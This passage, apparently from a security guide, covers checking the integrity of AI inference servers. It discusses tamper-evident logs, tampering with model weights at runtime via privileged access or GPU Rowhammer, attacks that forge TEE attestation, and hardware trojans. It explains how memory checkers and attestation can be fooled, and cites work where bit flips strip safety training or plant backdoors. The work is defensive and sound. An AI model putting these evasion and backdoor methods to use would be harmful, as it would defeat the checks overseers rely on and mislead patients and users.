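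The log also numbers each user's entries consecutively. To read them, the user sends a nonce and gets back a signed statement of the latest number, n. If any entry from 1 to n is missing, the check fails. A provider can still destroy the records or refuse to hand them over, but it can't pass off an incomplete set as complete.

CORDE added little delay when Shiina and colleagues ran 723 tasks from AppWorld, a test in which agents use imitation shopping, music and other apps. The average task took 154.34 seconds with CORDE and 153.66 without, an increase of 0.44%. Each declaration took about 43 milliseconds, and there were almost 19 per task. The percentage is low partly because the model was slow, and a two-second request with one outside call would take about 2% longer. All 13,402 requests that reached the outside apps matched a log entry.

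CORDE assumes that the provider won't deliberately make its declarations unreadable. A provider could, for example, encrypt the data before declaring it, and the user would see only that some data had been sent. That log entry would at least give the user a reason to ask questions.

### Protecting patch records and scanner logs

The clinic group doesn't need a system as elaborate as CORDE for its own records. The most useful measure is to send each entry to another machine as soon as the server writes it. A computer in the group's office could accept new entries without letting the server change or delete old ones. An intruder usually needs several steps to gain full control of a server, and by then the office computer would already have the entries about the early steps.

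An intruder with full control can stop the server from sending anything more, so the server should send a numbered message every minute, even when there is nothing to report. A gap in the numbers means entries were lost, and if the messages stop, that is a reason to investigate.

The server can also seal the copies it keeps, which helps if the network fails. It shares a secret key, k₁, with the office at the start and uses a new key for each entry:

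tagᵢ = MAC(kᵢ, entryᵢ)

kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ)

The server seals each entry with a MAC, a keyed hash that nobody can compute without the key. It then hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old one. An intruder who takes over just before entry 801 gets k₈₀₁ and can forge everything from then on, but would have to reverse the hash function to get k₈₀₀. The intruder therefore can't alter the first 800 entries without being detected, because the office still has k₁ and can use it to compute every key and check every MAC.

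The standard logging system on many Linux servers already includes a version of this. By default it changes the key every 15 minutes, so an intruder could rewrite up to 15 minutes of earlier entries. The protection also depends on erasing every copy of the old keys, and one may survive if the hosting company keeps backup snapshots of the server's memory.

Sealing doesn't stop an intruder from deleting the end of the log, making it look as if the server had stopped writing. The minute-by-minute messages help here too, because the office knows from them how far the log had got.

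This protects the clinic group from an intruder, but it doesn't protect a regulator from the clinic group, which has k₁ and could forge any entry. The group could put each day's entries in a Merkle tree and send the signed tree head to the regulator and the hosting company. The roots would add up to about 12 KB a year, and the regulator wouldn't see the entries. In a dispute, the group could reveal one entry with its inclusion proof. It should add a random number to every entry before hashing it, or someone could work out a short entry such as "0 threats found" by hashing likely guesses.

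### Unaltered doesn't mean true

A tamper-evident log preserves false entries as reliably as true ones. The malware on Ivanti's devices displayed a fake upgrade, and even a perfect log would have kept the false version number. Similarly, if a scanner crashes and reports "Infected files: 0", the log will keep that result even though the files might be infected.

An attack can also go unnoticed when the log entry is accurate. Hess and colleagues describe how a single Meta engineer could have altered the program that checks the operating system's files at start-up, so that it compared only the first 4 bytes of a 32-byte hash. The log would have contained the correct measurement of the altered program, and ordinary tests would have passed. The engineer could then have found a malicious file with the same 4 bytes in a feasible number of attempts, about 4 billion. Meta has since automated its builds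 and made each program traceable to its source, but outsiders still can't rebuild the images. Hess and colleagues also call for public tools that automatically collect, verify and archive everything in such logs, because listing a malicious release doesn't reduce the harm if nobody checks it.

It is harder to show that a log is complete than that its entries are accurate. Numbering entries consecutively makes it possible to detect a deleted entry, but not an event that nobody recorded. In the clinic group's patch history, someone rolled the serving software back to 2.2 without making an entry, and hashing the log would not reveal the omission.

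The best approach is to make an action impossible without a log entry, as Apple does with software releases and CORDE does with disclosures. The clinic group could do the same by having its key service release the key that decrypts the weights only to a virtual machine whose measurements are in the log. The log entry still wouldn't cover later changes in memory.

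## Changes made after the weights are loaded

Log entries and attestation reports record what a server loaded, but the model's answers come from what is in memory now, which could have changed since. The clinic group's loader hashes the 30 weight files and then starts the model. If the group restarts the server once a month, the model runs from memory for that month and nobody checks the weights until the next restart.

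Programmers call this a gap between the time of check and the time of use. During the gap, the copy in memory can change while the files on the disk stay as the developer signed them. The operating system's kernel and the GPU driver can normally write to GPU memory, and so can some firmware. An intruder who gets in through the BMC, using flaws like those NVIDIA's researchers exploited, can take over the operating system and reach the GPUs from there. Memory can also develop faults with no attacker involved.

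### The Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstration

Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026), published on 29 October, presents a demonstration of such a change in partnership with NVIDIA. The researchers remotely altered a model's weights while it was running. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, reports that the model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan and, in another case, advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care immediately. Eclypsium says that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users notice nothing.

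International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes the researchers' term for the problem, an "integrity gap" between what the server loaded and what is producing the answers. Eclypsium describes the attack as invisible to traditional security controls. Those controls miss it because the files still match their hashes, the start-up measurements are still correct, and a malware scanner finds no new program on the disk.

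Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, reports that an attacker's easiest target is the host machine, including its operating system, kernel and graphics drivers. An attacker could also get in through firmware, memory controllers or management processors. Geller also quotes an example in which a small change makes a code-writing model more likely to choose an unsafe software library or weaken certificate checks. A programmer might mistake either for an ordinary error by the model.

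NVIDIA's spokesperson replied that the industry already knew of these hypothetical scenarios and that strong memory access protections block them. The protections probably do stop an attacker who controls only an ordinary program or a single device. But on a server without a TEE, the kernel and the driver set up most of these protections, so an intruder who controls that software can bypass them. The demonstration therefore shows how much damage a privileged intruder can do, but gives little evidence of how hard it is to gain that privilege.

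Eclypsium sells products for protecting AI infrastructure, so it has a commercial interest in alarming people. It shared the research exclusively with CNN, as Lyngaas reported in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (2026). But two independent hardware security experts reportedly endorsed the findings, and Eclypsium has reportedly briefed CISA and the US National Security Agency. Its senior vice president, John Loucaides, urged people who worry about models not to neglect the computers that run them. Geller concludes that AI companies need safeguards for this infrastructure and that their business customers need to oversee them.

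### Rowhammer on a GPU

An attacker may be able to change the loaded weights without controlling the operating system. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge in a row of cells, and they refresh every row many times a second because the charge leaks. If a program reads one row often enough between two refreshes, it can disturb a neighbouring row and flip a bit there, an effect called *Rowhammer*. The attacking program never writes to the victim's data, so the permissions that normally keep programs apart don't stop it.

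Researchers have studied Rowhammer in ordinary main memory for more than a decade. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to show it on a separate GPU, the NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. They tested four sections of its memory for about 30 hours each and found eight bits they could flip. The same tests flipped no bits on an A100 server card or an RTX 3080 laptop card.

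The attacker has an ordinary user's permissions and takes turns with the victim on a shared GPU with error correction turned off. For each of five image-recognition models, the researchers arranged for the weights to land on one of the weak bits, flipped it, and measured the model's accuracy. With one flip, the best model's accuracy fell from 80.26% to 0.08%, and with another to 0.02%. Random guessing among the test's 1,000 categories would give 0.1%.

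The damage depends on which weight and which bit the flip hits, so not every attempt worked this well. The researchers made 50 attempts per model, which took about half an hour, and reported the worst result. On average, eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99% of a model's accuracy. Two of the four flips they tried hit less important bits and never lowered accuracy by more than 0.08 percentage points.

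The 16-bit format used in this test shows why. It has one sign bit s, five exponent bits that form a number e, and ten fraction bits that form a number m. For ordinary values,

weight = (−1)ˢ × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

For a weight of 0.5, s is 0, e is 14 (01110 in binary) and m is 0. Flipping the first bit of e gives 11110, which is 30, so the weight becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768.

| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New value |
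|---|---|
| Top exponent bit | 32,768 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | about 0.5005 |

Most weights in a model are smaller than 1, so their top exponent bit is 0 and flipping it multiplies them by 65,536. Any calculation that uses the changed weight then gives a huge result, which outweighs the contributions of all the other weights and spreads through the later layers of the model. In bfloat16, which has eight exponent bits, the increase is far larger.

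### The attacks of 2026

NVIDIA responded to GPUHammer by publishing a list of affected cards and recommending error correction for most of them, according to Tom's Hardware. Later attacks give the attacker control of far more than one bit, and the latest works even with error correction on.

Some bit-flip attacks target the GPU's *page tables*, which record the part of memory that each program may use. If an attacker flips the right bit in a page table, a program can access someone else's memory. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes how two teams used GPU memory to take full control of the host machine. Their attacks work only if the IOMMU, which limits the parts of main memory a device can reach, is off. Many servers' start-up settings leave it off by default.

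Lin, Yan and colleagues (*GPUBreach*, 2026) took control of a host with the IOMMU on. They used an A6000 GPU without error correction and needed only to be able to run an ordinary program on it. They could also read other programs' data in GPU memory, including secret cryptographic keys and a language model's weights.

In one experiment, the researchers left the weights alone and changed a single instruction in the GPU's copy of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for the arithmetic that models rely on. Accuracy fell from as much as 80% to 0%. An inspector who hashed the weights in memory would have found them all correct.

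Two cloud companies the researchers looked at rented out such cards with error correction off by default. NVIDIA heard about the attack in November 2025 and replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice.

Error correction on these cards adds one byte of check data to every 16 bytes of memory, and those 16 bytes can hold eight weights. It corrects a single flipped bit and detects two. If three bits flip together, it may treat them as a single error and change the wrong bit. GPUHammer produced so few flips that three in the same 16 bytes would have been extremely unlikely.

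Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) made it much more likely in *GPUThor*. On an A6000 with error correction off, they produced about 114,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. The attacker can therefore flip about one bit in 70,000 instead of one in 500 million. The time to find a usable flip and take over the machine fell from almost 22 hours to about a minute.

With error correction on, four days of hammering caused 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't correct, and one that it silently got wrong. Each detected error shuts the GPU down, which an attacker could use to disrupt a service. The card keeps working for about 10 milliseconds before it shuts down, which was long enough to take over a host with its IOMMU off. The silent error allowed a takeover even with the IOMMU on. The preparation took about four days and the final step under two minutes.

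This attack worked on the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, which are all cards of one generation. It failed on the newer cards the researchers tried and on one card with high-bandwidth memory, the type used in large AI servers. Lin and colleagues reported the attack to NVIDIA in April 2026, and NVIDIA asked them to wait until 25 August, when it planned to issue a security notice.

The clinic group is fairly well protected if its server has H100 GPUs, because they use high-bandwidth memory with built-in error correction and no other tenant shares them. An attacker would first have to run a program on the server, perhaps by hiding it in a model file. But a failed attack doesn't prove that a card is safe. *GPUBreach* points out that NVIDIA's notice suggests several generations may be affected, including the H100's.

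### Wrecking a model and altering it quietly

A bit flip that turns 0.5 into 32,768 is damaging but easy to notice. The clinic group's staff would get nonsense instead of patient summaries and stop using the system. The chest pain answer is more dangerous because it reads like ordinary medical advice, and the model's other answers may still be correct.

A change that is hard to notice takes more preparation, because the attacker has to work out which weights to alter and by how much, then check that the other answers stay the same. The clinic group's model is open-weight, so an attacker can do this on their own identical copy. The edit can be tiny. Changing 1,000 weights alters 2 KB of the 140 GB, or one part in 70 million.

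An intruder who controls the kernel or the page tables can easily write those 2 KB. An attacker limited to Rowhammer can flip only the bits that happen to be weak, but a few may be enough. The small number of flips in the early GPU attacks is therefore limited reassurance. Lin and colleagues cite research in which at most 25 chosen flips made language models ignore their safety training, and a study in which a single flip planted a backdoor in a neural network.

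### What the defences cost and cover

| Defence | Approximate cost | What it prevents or detects | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error correction | 6.5% of memory and 3–10% of speed on an A6000; built in on an H100 | Single flipped bits | Changes by privileged software; some groups of three flips |
| Confidential GPU mode | 6.7% longer wait for a first word in one test | Changes by the host's software or another tenant | An intruder inside the virtual machine |
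| Repeated hashing of memory | Under 1% of the GPUs' time | Lasting changes to whatever it covers | Brief changes; a dishonest checker |
| Test questions | A few minutes a day | A wrecked model | Changes that no question touches |
| Restart from verified files | A few minutes without service | Removes changes that exist only in memory | An intruder who makes the change again |

Error correction is worth having even though GPUThor can defeat it, because it also repairs accidental faults. Based on the A6000 tests in *GPUHammer*, it would use about 25 GB of the 384 GB on the clinic group's eight cards, leaving plenty of room for the model. It does not protect against the kind of change that Eclypsium made, because when privileged software writes a new weight, the memory controller calculates matching check data for it, as it would for any other write.

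Lin and colleagues suggest that administrators watch the correction counters for a sudden rise in corrected errors, which may mean that somebody is hammering the memory. A failing memory chip could cause a similar rise. The counters become unreliable after a few thousand errors, so the clinic group should record them often.

Confidential mode prevents the most changes by keeping the host's software out of the GPU's memory. Lin and colleagues note that it also gives whole GPUs to one virtual machine, so an attacker can't launch a Rowhammer attack from a neighbouring one. They didn't test Rowhammer in this mode.

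The H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory, and even full memory encryption wouldn't necessarily detect a change. With a common encryption method, flipping one encrypted bit scrambles a 16-byte block, which holds eight 16-bit weights. Half of all 16-bit values have the top exponent bit set, which would make a weight abnormally large, and the chance that none of the eight scrambled weights has it set is 1 in 256. An attacker attempting a subtle edit would therefore almost certainly produce at least one abnormally large weight. Detecting the change reliably would require a keyed hash for each block.

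Test questions with known answers take little effort to run and will reveal a badly damaged model within seconds, but they are poor at finding subtle changes. If a change affects one question in 10,000, a set of 200 random questions has only a 2% chance of including an affected question. The clinic group can improve its chances by testing the subjects where a wrong answer would do most harm, such as chest pain and drug doses, and by keeping the questions secret. Statistical tests of the outputs can be more sensitive than marking answers right or wrong.

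Restarts limit how long a change in memory can last. If the clinic group restarts the server every night, a change survives for 12 hours on average, compared with about 15 days with monthly restarts. A restart also destroys the evidence, so the group should hash the memory first. If the intruder still controls the host, they may need less than a minute to make another change.

### How often 140 GB can be rechecked

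Each of the clinic group's eight GPUs holds about 17.5 GB of weights. The speeds below are assumptions, but they give an idea of what is possible:

| Where the hashing takes place | Assumed speed | Time for 140 GB | Reasonable schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| On all eight GPUs at once | 100 GB per second each | About 0.2 seconds | Every minute |
| On one core of a main processor | 2 GB per second | 70 seconds | Every hour |
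| In the office, over the internet | 1 gigabit per second | About 19 minutes | Every night |

A GPU can reach such speeds by hashing thousands of small pieces at the same time and combining the hashes in a Merkle tree. Checking every minute would take 0.3% of the GPU's time, which is too little to be a reason to check less often.

The clinic group can't check the weights in memory against its manifest, because the serving software divides each layer among the eight GPUs and may rearrange or convert the numbers, so the data won't match the hashes of the 30 files. The group should instead take new reference values from memory straight after a verified start, preferably on a separate, clean server with the same software and settings. An update to the serving software may change these values.

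The recheck should also cover the configuration and, because of attacks like the one on cuBLAS, the GPU's program code. It can't cover the model's working data for each conversation, which changes with every word and so has no reference value to compare it with.

Hashing a random sample of the memory has the same weakness as hashing only a few of the files. If each check covers a random 1% of the pieces of memory, 100 checks have only a 63% chance of finding a lasting edit to one piece. Hashing the pieces in order, 1% at a time, would find it within 100 checks.

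An attacker can also change the weights for one conversation and then restore them. If checks come at random times, on average T seconds apart, the chance that at least one falls within a change lasting t seconds is

P = 1 − e^(−t/T)

If checks come at random times, averaging a minute apart, they have a 39% chance of catching a change that lasts 30 seconds. If they average an hour apart, the chance is 0.8%. If the checks come at fixed times, an attacker who knows the schedule can avoid them all.

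### A checker on a compromised host

These figures apply only if the checking program and the data it reads can be trusted. If an intruder controls the host the program runs on, a matching hash is almost no evidence that nothing has changed, because the intruder can replace the program or give it false data.

Sending a nonce with each request doesn't solve this. Suppose the office asks for a hash of the nonce and the weights together. An intruder who edited 1,000 weights can keep the 2 KB of original values and substitute them during the calculation. The hash will be correct, and the substitution adds too little delay for the office to detect by timing the response. Copying all 140 GB to the office doesn't help either, because the intruder also controls what the server sends.

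Such a checker still detects accidental memory faults and tampering with the GPU's memory by attackers who don't control the host, so a mismatch deserves investigation. But if an intruder controls the host, a clean result is as uninformative as a clean malware scan of a server with an implant in its BMC.

The checker therefore has to run somewhere the intruder can't reach. For the clinic group, the best available place is inside the confidential virtual machine, where the host's software can't alter it. The checker can put its result and the office's nonce into a new signed quote, so that the host can't forge the result. This fails if the signing keys are no longer secret. It also fails if the intruder has got into the virtual machine itself, for example through a flaw in the serving software, because the checker is then as exposed as the model. The clinic group would then have to rely on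 evidence from outside the machine, starting with the model's answers.

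## Physical attacks and the limits of hardware inspection

A signed quote is only as trustworthy as the keys it depends on. On the clinic group's Intel server, a key unique to the processor certifies the key that signs the quotes, and the certificate chain ends at Intel's root key.

The result therefore depends on the processor's key never having left the chip and on Intel having issued certificates only for keys in genuine chips, neither of which the clinic group can test.

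Anyone who has copied a processor's key can sign whatever measurements they like on any computer, even one without a TEE. They would put the office's nonce and their own public key into the forged quote, so every step of the exchange would succeed. Many checkers accept any genuine processor, so one stolen key could deceive all of them. False certificates would be worse. Intel, a thief with its main key, or a government that could order Intel to use that key could certify a key that was never in a chip, and Intel's customers could not detect it.

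*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's TEE, lists the same assumptions for AMD's chips and adds others, including that the firmware of AMD's security processor has no exploitable flaws and that whoever hosts the machine does not physically attack it.

### Three attacks on server memory

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that cheaply break that last assumption. All three use an *interposer*, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

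| Attack | Equipment | Memory | Processors affected | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | Intel's third-generation Xeon (SGX) | The attestation key |
| Battering RAM | About $50 | DDR4 | Intel's third-generation Xeon (SGX), AMD (SEV-SNP) | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 (SGX, TDX), AMD's Zen 5 (SEV-SNP) | Intel's attestation key, or keys used by programs on either make |

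SGX is an older Intel TEE that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. DDR5 is the newer type of memory that current servers use.

The attacks exploit the way these processors encrypt their memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so an attacker who can't decrypt the traffic can still see when data repeats. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 MB of memory. Intel gave up some protection so that the server version could cover up to 1 TB.

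WireTap only records encrypted traffic, using an interposer that can be made from second-hand electronics, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. The researchers worked out the attestation key from repetitions in that traffic, which, they told The Hacker News (2025), "allows any hacker to masquerade as genuine SGX hardware". Battering RAM makes two memory addresses lead to the same place, which lets the attacker read and change protected data. The Battering RAM team had published a cheaper attack in 2024, and KU Leuven, where some of them work, says that Intel and AMD fixed that one in software but left the underlying hardware exposed.

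Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended the WireTap attack to DDR5 memory in *TEE.fail*. Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for such an attack at about $170,000, but they built theirs with tweezers, simple soldering irons and an outdated logic analyser. The attacker also has to control the server's operating system, which the machine's owner already does.

Researchers took a certified key from an Intel machine with the status "UpToDate", the best rating that Intel's attestation gives. A policy of refusing processors that lack security updates would therefore not have blocked evidence forged with that key.

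With that key, they could also present NVIDIA's evidence from a different computer as their own. They passed NVIDIA's attestation for a language-model application while running it without any TEE protection. NVIDIA's signature was genuine, but the signed evidence came from a GPU that wasn't running the application. A forged quote can also claim that the software linking the processor to the GPU is the approved version when it isn't. An inspector would have seen valid evidence from two manufacturers without learning anything about the model that was answering.

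Traffic between GPUs may also be exposed. *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, is about a mode in which GPUs exchange data unencrypted. According to a reply, a physical attack could compromise this data, but equipment for reading NVIDIA's proprietary connection may be hard to get. If the clinic group's eight GPUs used this mode, parts of the model's calculations would cross the board unencrypted.

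### The makers' reply

Intel and AMD both responded that they do not promise protection against physical attacks. Intel (2025) cites its 2021 paper, which said that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality and no protection against physical replay or alteration. Intel decided not to list WireTap or Battering RAM as vulnerabilities, and its *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains that position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no mitigation.

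The reply is fair in that both companies had documented the limit before anyone exploited it. But many customers use a TEE because they don't want to trust the company that holds the machine, so the makers have excluded the attacker those customers worry about most. The same is true for some blockchain services, which let strangers join with a server at any location as long as it passes attestation.

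A maker may be able to fix attacks that its threat model doesn't promise to stop. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) covers another physical attack, on the security processor. AMD calls this attack out of scope too, but released firmware to counter it. TEE.fail is harder to counter. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update can change how existing processors encrypt their memory.

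### The attacks of 2026

The DDR5 interposers of 2025 could only observe memory traffic. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presented one that interferes with DDR5 memory at full speed. Its parts cost $159, and installing it takes minutes. The attacker needs physical access only for the installation and does everything afterwards in software.

The device makes the memory discard selected writes without the processor detecting it. The old data remains in memory and still decrypts correctly, so the processor uses it. On Intel TDX, this let the researchers start a virtual machine with any software they liked and replace its launch measurement with that of an approved one. The processor then signed the false measurement.

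DDRop is troubling because it falsifies the measurement in memory before it is signed, while the attestation key stays secret and Intel's certificate remains valid. If a technician at the hosting company used this attack on the clinic group's server, the office would see the approved measurement and release the key to the patient records. The later registers wouldn't help, because a malicious first program can record the measurements of a clean start in them.

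Intel recommended a stronger memory mode as extra protection against Battering RAM. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that this mode prevents DDRop from tampering with other customers' virtual machines, but does not prevent an attacker from forging the measurement of their own virtual machine. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that this is the first interposer attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. DDRop can also interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD's chips, but the researchers describe forged attestation only for Intel's.

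Other attacks of 2026 need no physical access at all. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. AMD uses this secret to prevent old firmware from posing as new. In simplified form, the processor starts with the root secret, s₂₅₅, and hashes it repeatedly:

sᵥ₋₁ = H(sᵥ)

Firmware with security version 4 receives s₄, the result of 251 hashes, and derives its signing key from it. Version 3 receives s₃. Hashing s₄ once more gives s₃, but nobody can reverse the hash to get s₄ from s₃. An attacker who takes over old firmware therefore can't sign as the new version.

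An attacker with the root secret can compute the value for every version, so Shen and Qin could forge valid reports for any firmware version, including ones with fixes that the server lacked. The attacker needs full control of the host's software and the ability to rewrite the firmware's flash chip. Shen and Qin rewrote the chip through the BMC.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* calls the first stage of the attack a legacy problem that firmware has prevented since 2021. AMD told the researchers that the second stage needed no action because it depends on the first. This isn't very reassuring, because the start-up code fixed in the chip still accepts the old firmware. An attacker can put the old firmware back, extract the secret, and then sign as the newest version, without the downgrade showing in the attestation report.

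XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a different software-only attack on SEV-SNP. A malicious *hypervisor*, the host program that runs virtual machines, redirects the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. The start-up checks pass even though important memory protections are never set up. The hypervisor can then read and change protected memory or forge valid attestation reports.

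No fix for the memory attacks appears to be close. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for one, because it would require a new memory encryption engine inside the processor. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will replace SGX with TDX and add secure connections to devices and cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers. Neither addition would stop an interposer on the memory. In *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, Amir (2026) reports that AMD is building protection against physical tampering into the back of some of its silicon, but this seems to be for its reprogrammable Versal chips, not its server processors.

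### Who still benefits from attestation

Interposer attacks matter little to a customer worried about network intruders, because those intruders can't reach the memory slots. But anyone who takes over the host can run the software-only attacks, so the customer should still avoid processors with known unfixed flaws, even if they report new firmware. The customer should also accept evidence only from its own processors, because an attacker could buy a server and extract a key from it.

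The clinic group must also consider the hosting company's staff. De Meulemeester and colleagues list insiders, tampering during delivery, and government-compelled access as risks. The hosting company itself has little to gain from altering patient summaries and a lot to lose if someone finds out. A dishonest technician is a more plausible attacker, but would need control of the server's software as well as physical access to the rack.

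An outside auditor who distrusts the operator is in a much weaker position, because the operator holds the machine, controls its software and can take as long as it likes. The equipment for a physical attack costs less than one GPU. Attestation still helps reveal mistakes, because an operator who forgot to install an update probably won't forge a quote to hide it. An operator who does forge one can't later call it an oversight. But if the operator has a strong reason to cheat, the auditor shouldn't treat a valid quote as proof of what the machine is running.

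### Proving who holds the machine

Attestation gives evidence about software but not about who could open the machine's case. Several schemes try to provide the missing evidence by linking a processor to an organisation or place that the inspector trusts.

In Sakurai's scheme, an organisation reads the unique identifier of each of its processors and signs a certificate for it. The checker performs ordinary attestation, then confirms that the identifier in the evidence matches the one in the organisation's certificate. A key stolen from a processor elsewhere fails this test because the processor maker's certificate ties the key to that other processor's identifier. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel machines. If the organisation sells a server, it can revoke the certificate without waiting for the maker.

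Intel offers a similar scheme for its own processors, while AMD lets registered cloud companies use a signing key that identifies them. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) instead matches the TEE's report with a quote from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified. Sakurai points out that this check takes 300 to 550 milliseconds and introduces the TPM's own weaknesses. A separate group, the Proof of Cloud Alliance, keeps a shared register of processors and their locations. Members may have to see a machine in person, and a majority must approve each entry.

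All of these schemes depend on trusting the organisation that signs the certificate. A certificate from a large cloud company would help the clinic group, because the company guards its buildings and has a reputation to protect. If the operator is the suspect, its own certificate is not evidence, and the auditor needs an independent party to vouch for the site. Even then, a certificate records only where a processor was when it was registered. If someone later moves the machine to another building, it keeps the same identifier, so the certificate does not reveal the move.

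### Seals, revocation and a second maker

An auditor could put the server in a sealed cage with cameras and return to check the seals. This should deter casual tampering, but in 1997 Roger Johnston and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory reported that they could defeat all 94 kinds of seal they studied with quick, cheap methods. Some security modules erase their keys if a sensor detects that someone has opened the case. Protecting a GPU server this way is difficult because the server needs cooling, many cables and regular repairs.

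Opening the server before sealing it is worthwhile, because an inspector who knows what to look for can see a board between a memory module and its slot. An attacker could avoid detection by hiding the electronics inside a modified memory module. The inspector can reduce that risk by bringing new modules and installing them personally.

Revoking stolen keys works only after somebody discovers the theft. An interposer that only records signals changes neither the server nor the key it reveals. When a secret is fixed in the chip, as in EPYC Milan, the owner can't replace it, so revoking it means retiring the processor.

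Using hardware from several makers helps protect against a dishonest or compromised manufacturer. If two makers' evidence each has a 1% chance of being false, and the failures are independent, the chance that both are false is 1 in 10,000. Apple relies on this idea for its servers in Google's data centres. But an operator with physical access can attack both chips, so the failures may not be independent. TEE.fail also shows that a second maker's evidence adds nothing if it can come from another machine. The two chips have to check each other directly, without relying on software that one of them has attested.

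### Looking inside a chip

In the cases discussed so far, the chip itself has been genuine. A *hardware trojan* is a malicious change to a chip's circuits, made during design or manufacture. It usually does nothing until something triggers it, such as a rare sequence of data, so ordinary tests don't reveal it.

A hardware trojan can be very small. In *Designing and Implementing Malicious Hardware* (2008), King, Tucek and colleagues added 1,341 logic gates to a processor with about 1.8 million, which let an attacker log in to the machine with full control. A trojan in a server could leak the attestation key or give an outsider access to memory. The attacker could carry out the rest of the attack in software, so the trojan wouldn't need any circuitry specific to language models.

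The most thorough way to find a hidden change to a chip is to take the chip apart. A laboratory removes the package, strips away the circuit layer by layer, photographs each layer with an electron microscope and compares the images with the design. Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023). One group made 40 small changes to the designs of four chips, and another group tried to find where the designs and the manufactured chips differed. The second group found 37 of the changes, and the three it missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip, which had the smallest features. It also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million circuit elements, few enough to check by hand.

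These are good results, but they don't transfer easily to an AI server. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and is made with a much finer process. The method also requires the original design, which NVIDIA and Intel don't give to customers. X-ray imaging can now resolve details of about 4 nanometres without stripping the layers, but researchers did this on samples a few thousandths of a millimetre wide, which they had to cut out of a chip. With either method, the inspected chip can't go back into the server.

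Some trojans may not show up in the images. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues described one in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013) that adds no transistors or wires. It changes only the *doping*, the traces of other elements that determine how silicon conducts. The trojan could cut the number of possible outputs from Intel's random number generator design from 2¹²⁸ to 2³², about 4 billion, while the generator still passed its built-in tests. An attacker could try 4 billion keys quickly. Sugawara and colleagues showed in 2014 that an electron microscope can reveal such changes if the laboratory looks specifically for them.

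The alternative is to leave the chip intact and measure its *side channels*, such as power use, heat and radio emissions. Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues proposed this in *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting* (2007):

1. Measure several chips from one batch while they run the same program.
2. Take those chips apart to confirm that they are clean.
3. Measure every other chip with the same program.
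4. Set aside any chip that differs from the clean ones by more than normal variation in manufacturing would explain.

In simulations, this method detected trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the rest of the circuit. One ten-thousandth of an H100 is 8 million transistors. The login trojan's 1,341 gates need perhaps 5,000 transistors, so it would be more than a thousand times too small to detect this way. Measuring one region of the chip at a time would narrow the gap, but an inactive trojan uses hardly any power.

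### How many chips to test

Because imaging destroys the chip, an inspector can only test a sample and draw conclusions about the rest. If a share p of a large batch is altered and the inspector tests n chips at random, the chance of finding none is

P(none found) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips in a batch are altered and an inspector destroys 100 chips to test them, the chance of finding no altered chips and approving the batch is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If the laboratory recognises only 37 of every 40 altered chips, the chance rises to 39%.

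| Share of chips altered | Chips to test for a 95% chance of finding one | Cost at $30,000 per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $0.9 million |
| 1% | 299 | $9 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $90 million |

The table covers only the price of the chips and assumes that the laboratory never misses an alteration. A company with 100,000 GPUs might accept the second row. The clinic group has only eight GPUs, and if one of them is altered, destroying one at random has a one-in-eight chance of finding it.

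The formula also assumes that the altered chips are spread at random. An attacker targeting the clinic group would alter only the parts going to its server, so testing other chips from the same batch would find nothing. Buying parts without revealing who will use them and choosing the sample after delivery make this targeting harder.

### Closed designs and counterfeit parts

A chip that matches its design may still be unsafe. Shen and Qin exploited a weakness in AMD's own design for EPYC Milan, which prevented software from reading the fuses that hold the root secret but didn't properly prevent it from writing to them. Every genuine chip has this flaw, so a laboratory comparing one with AMD's drawings would have found a match. Only someone analysing how the design works could have spotted the problem.

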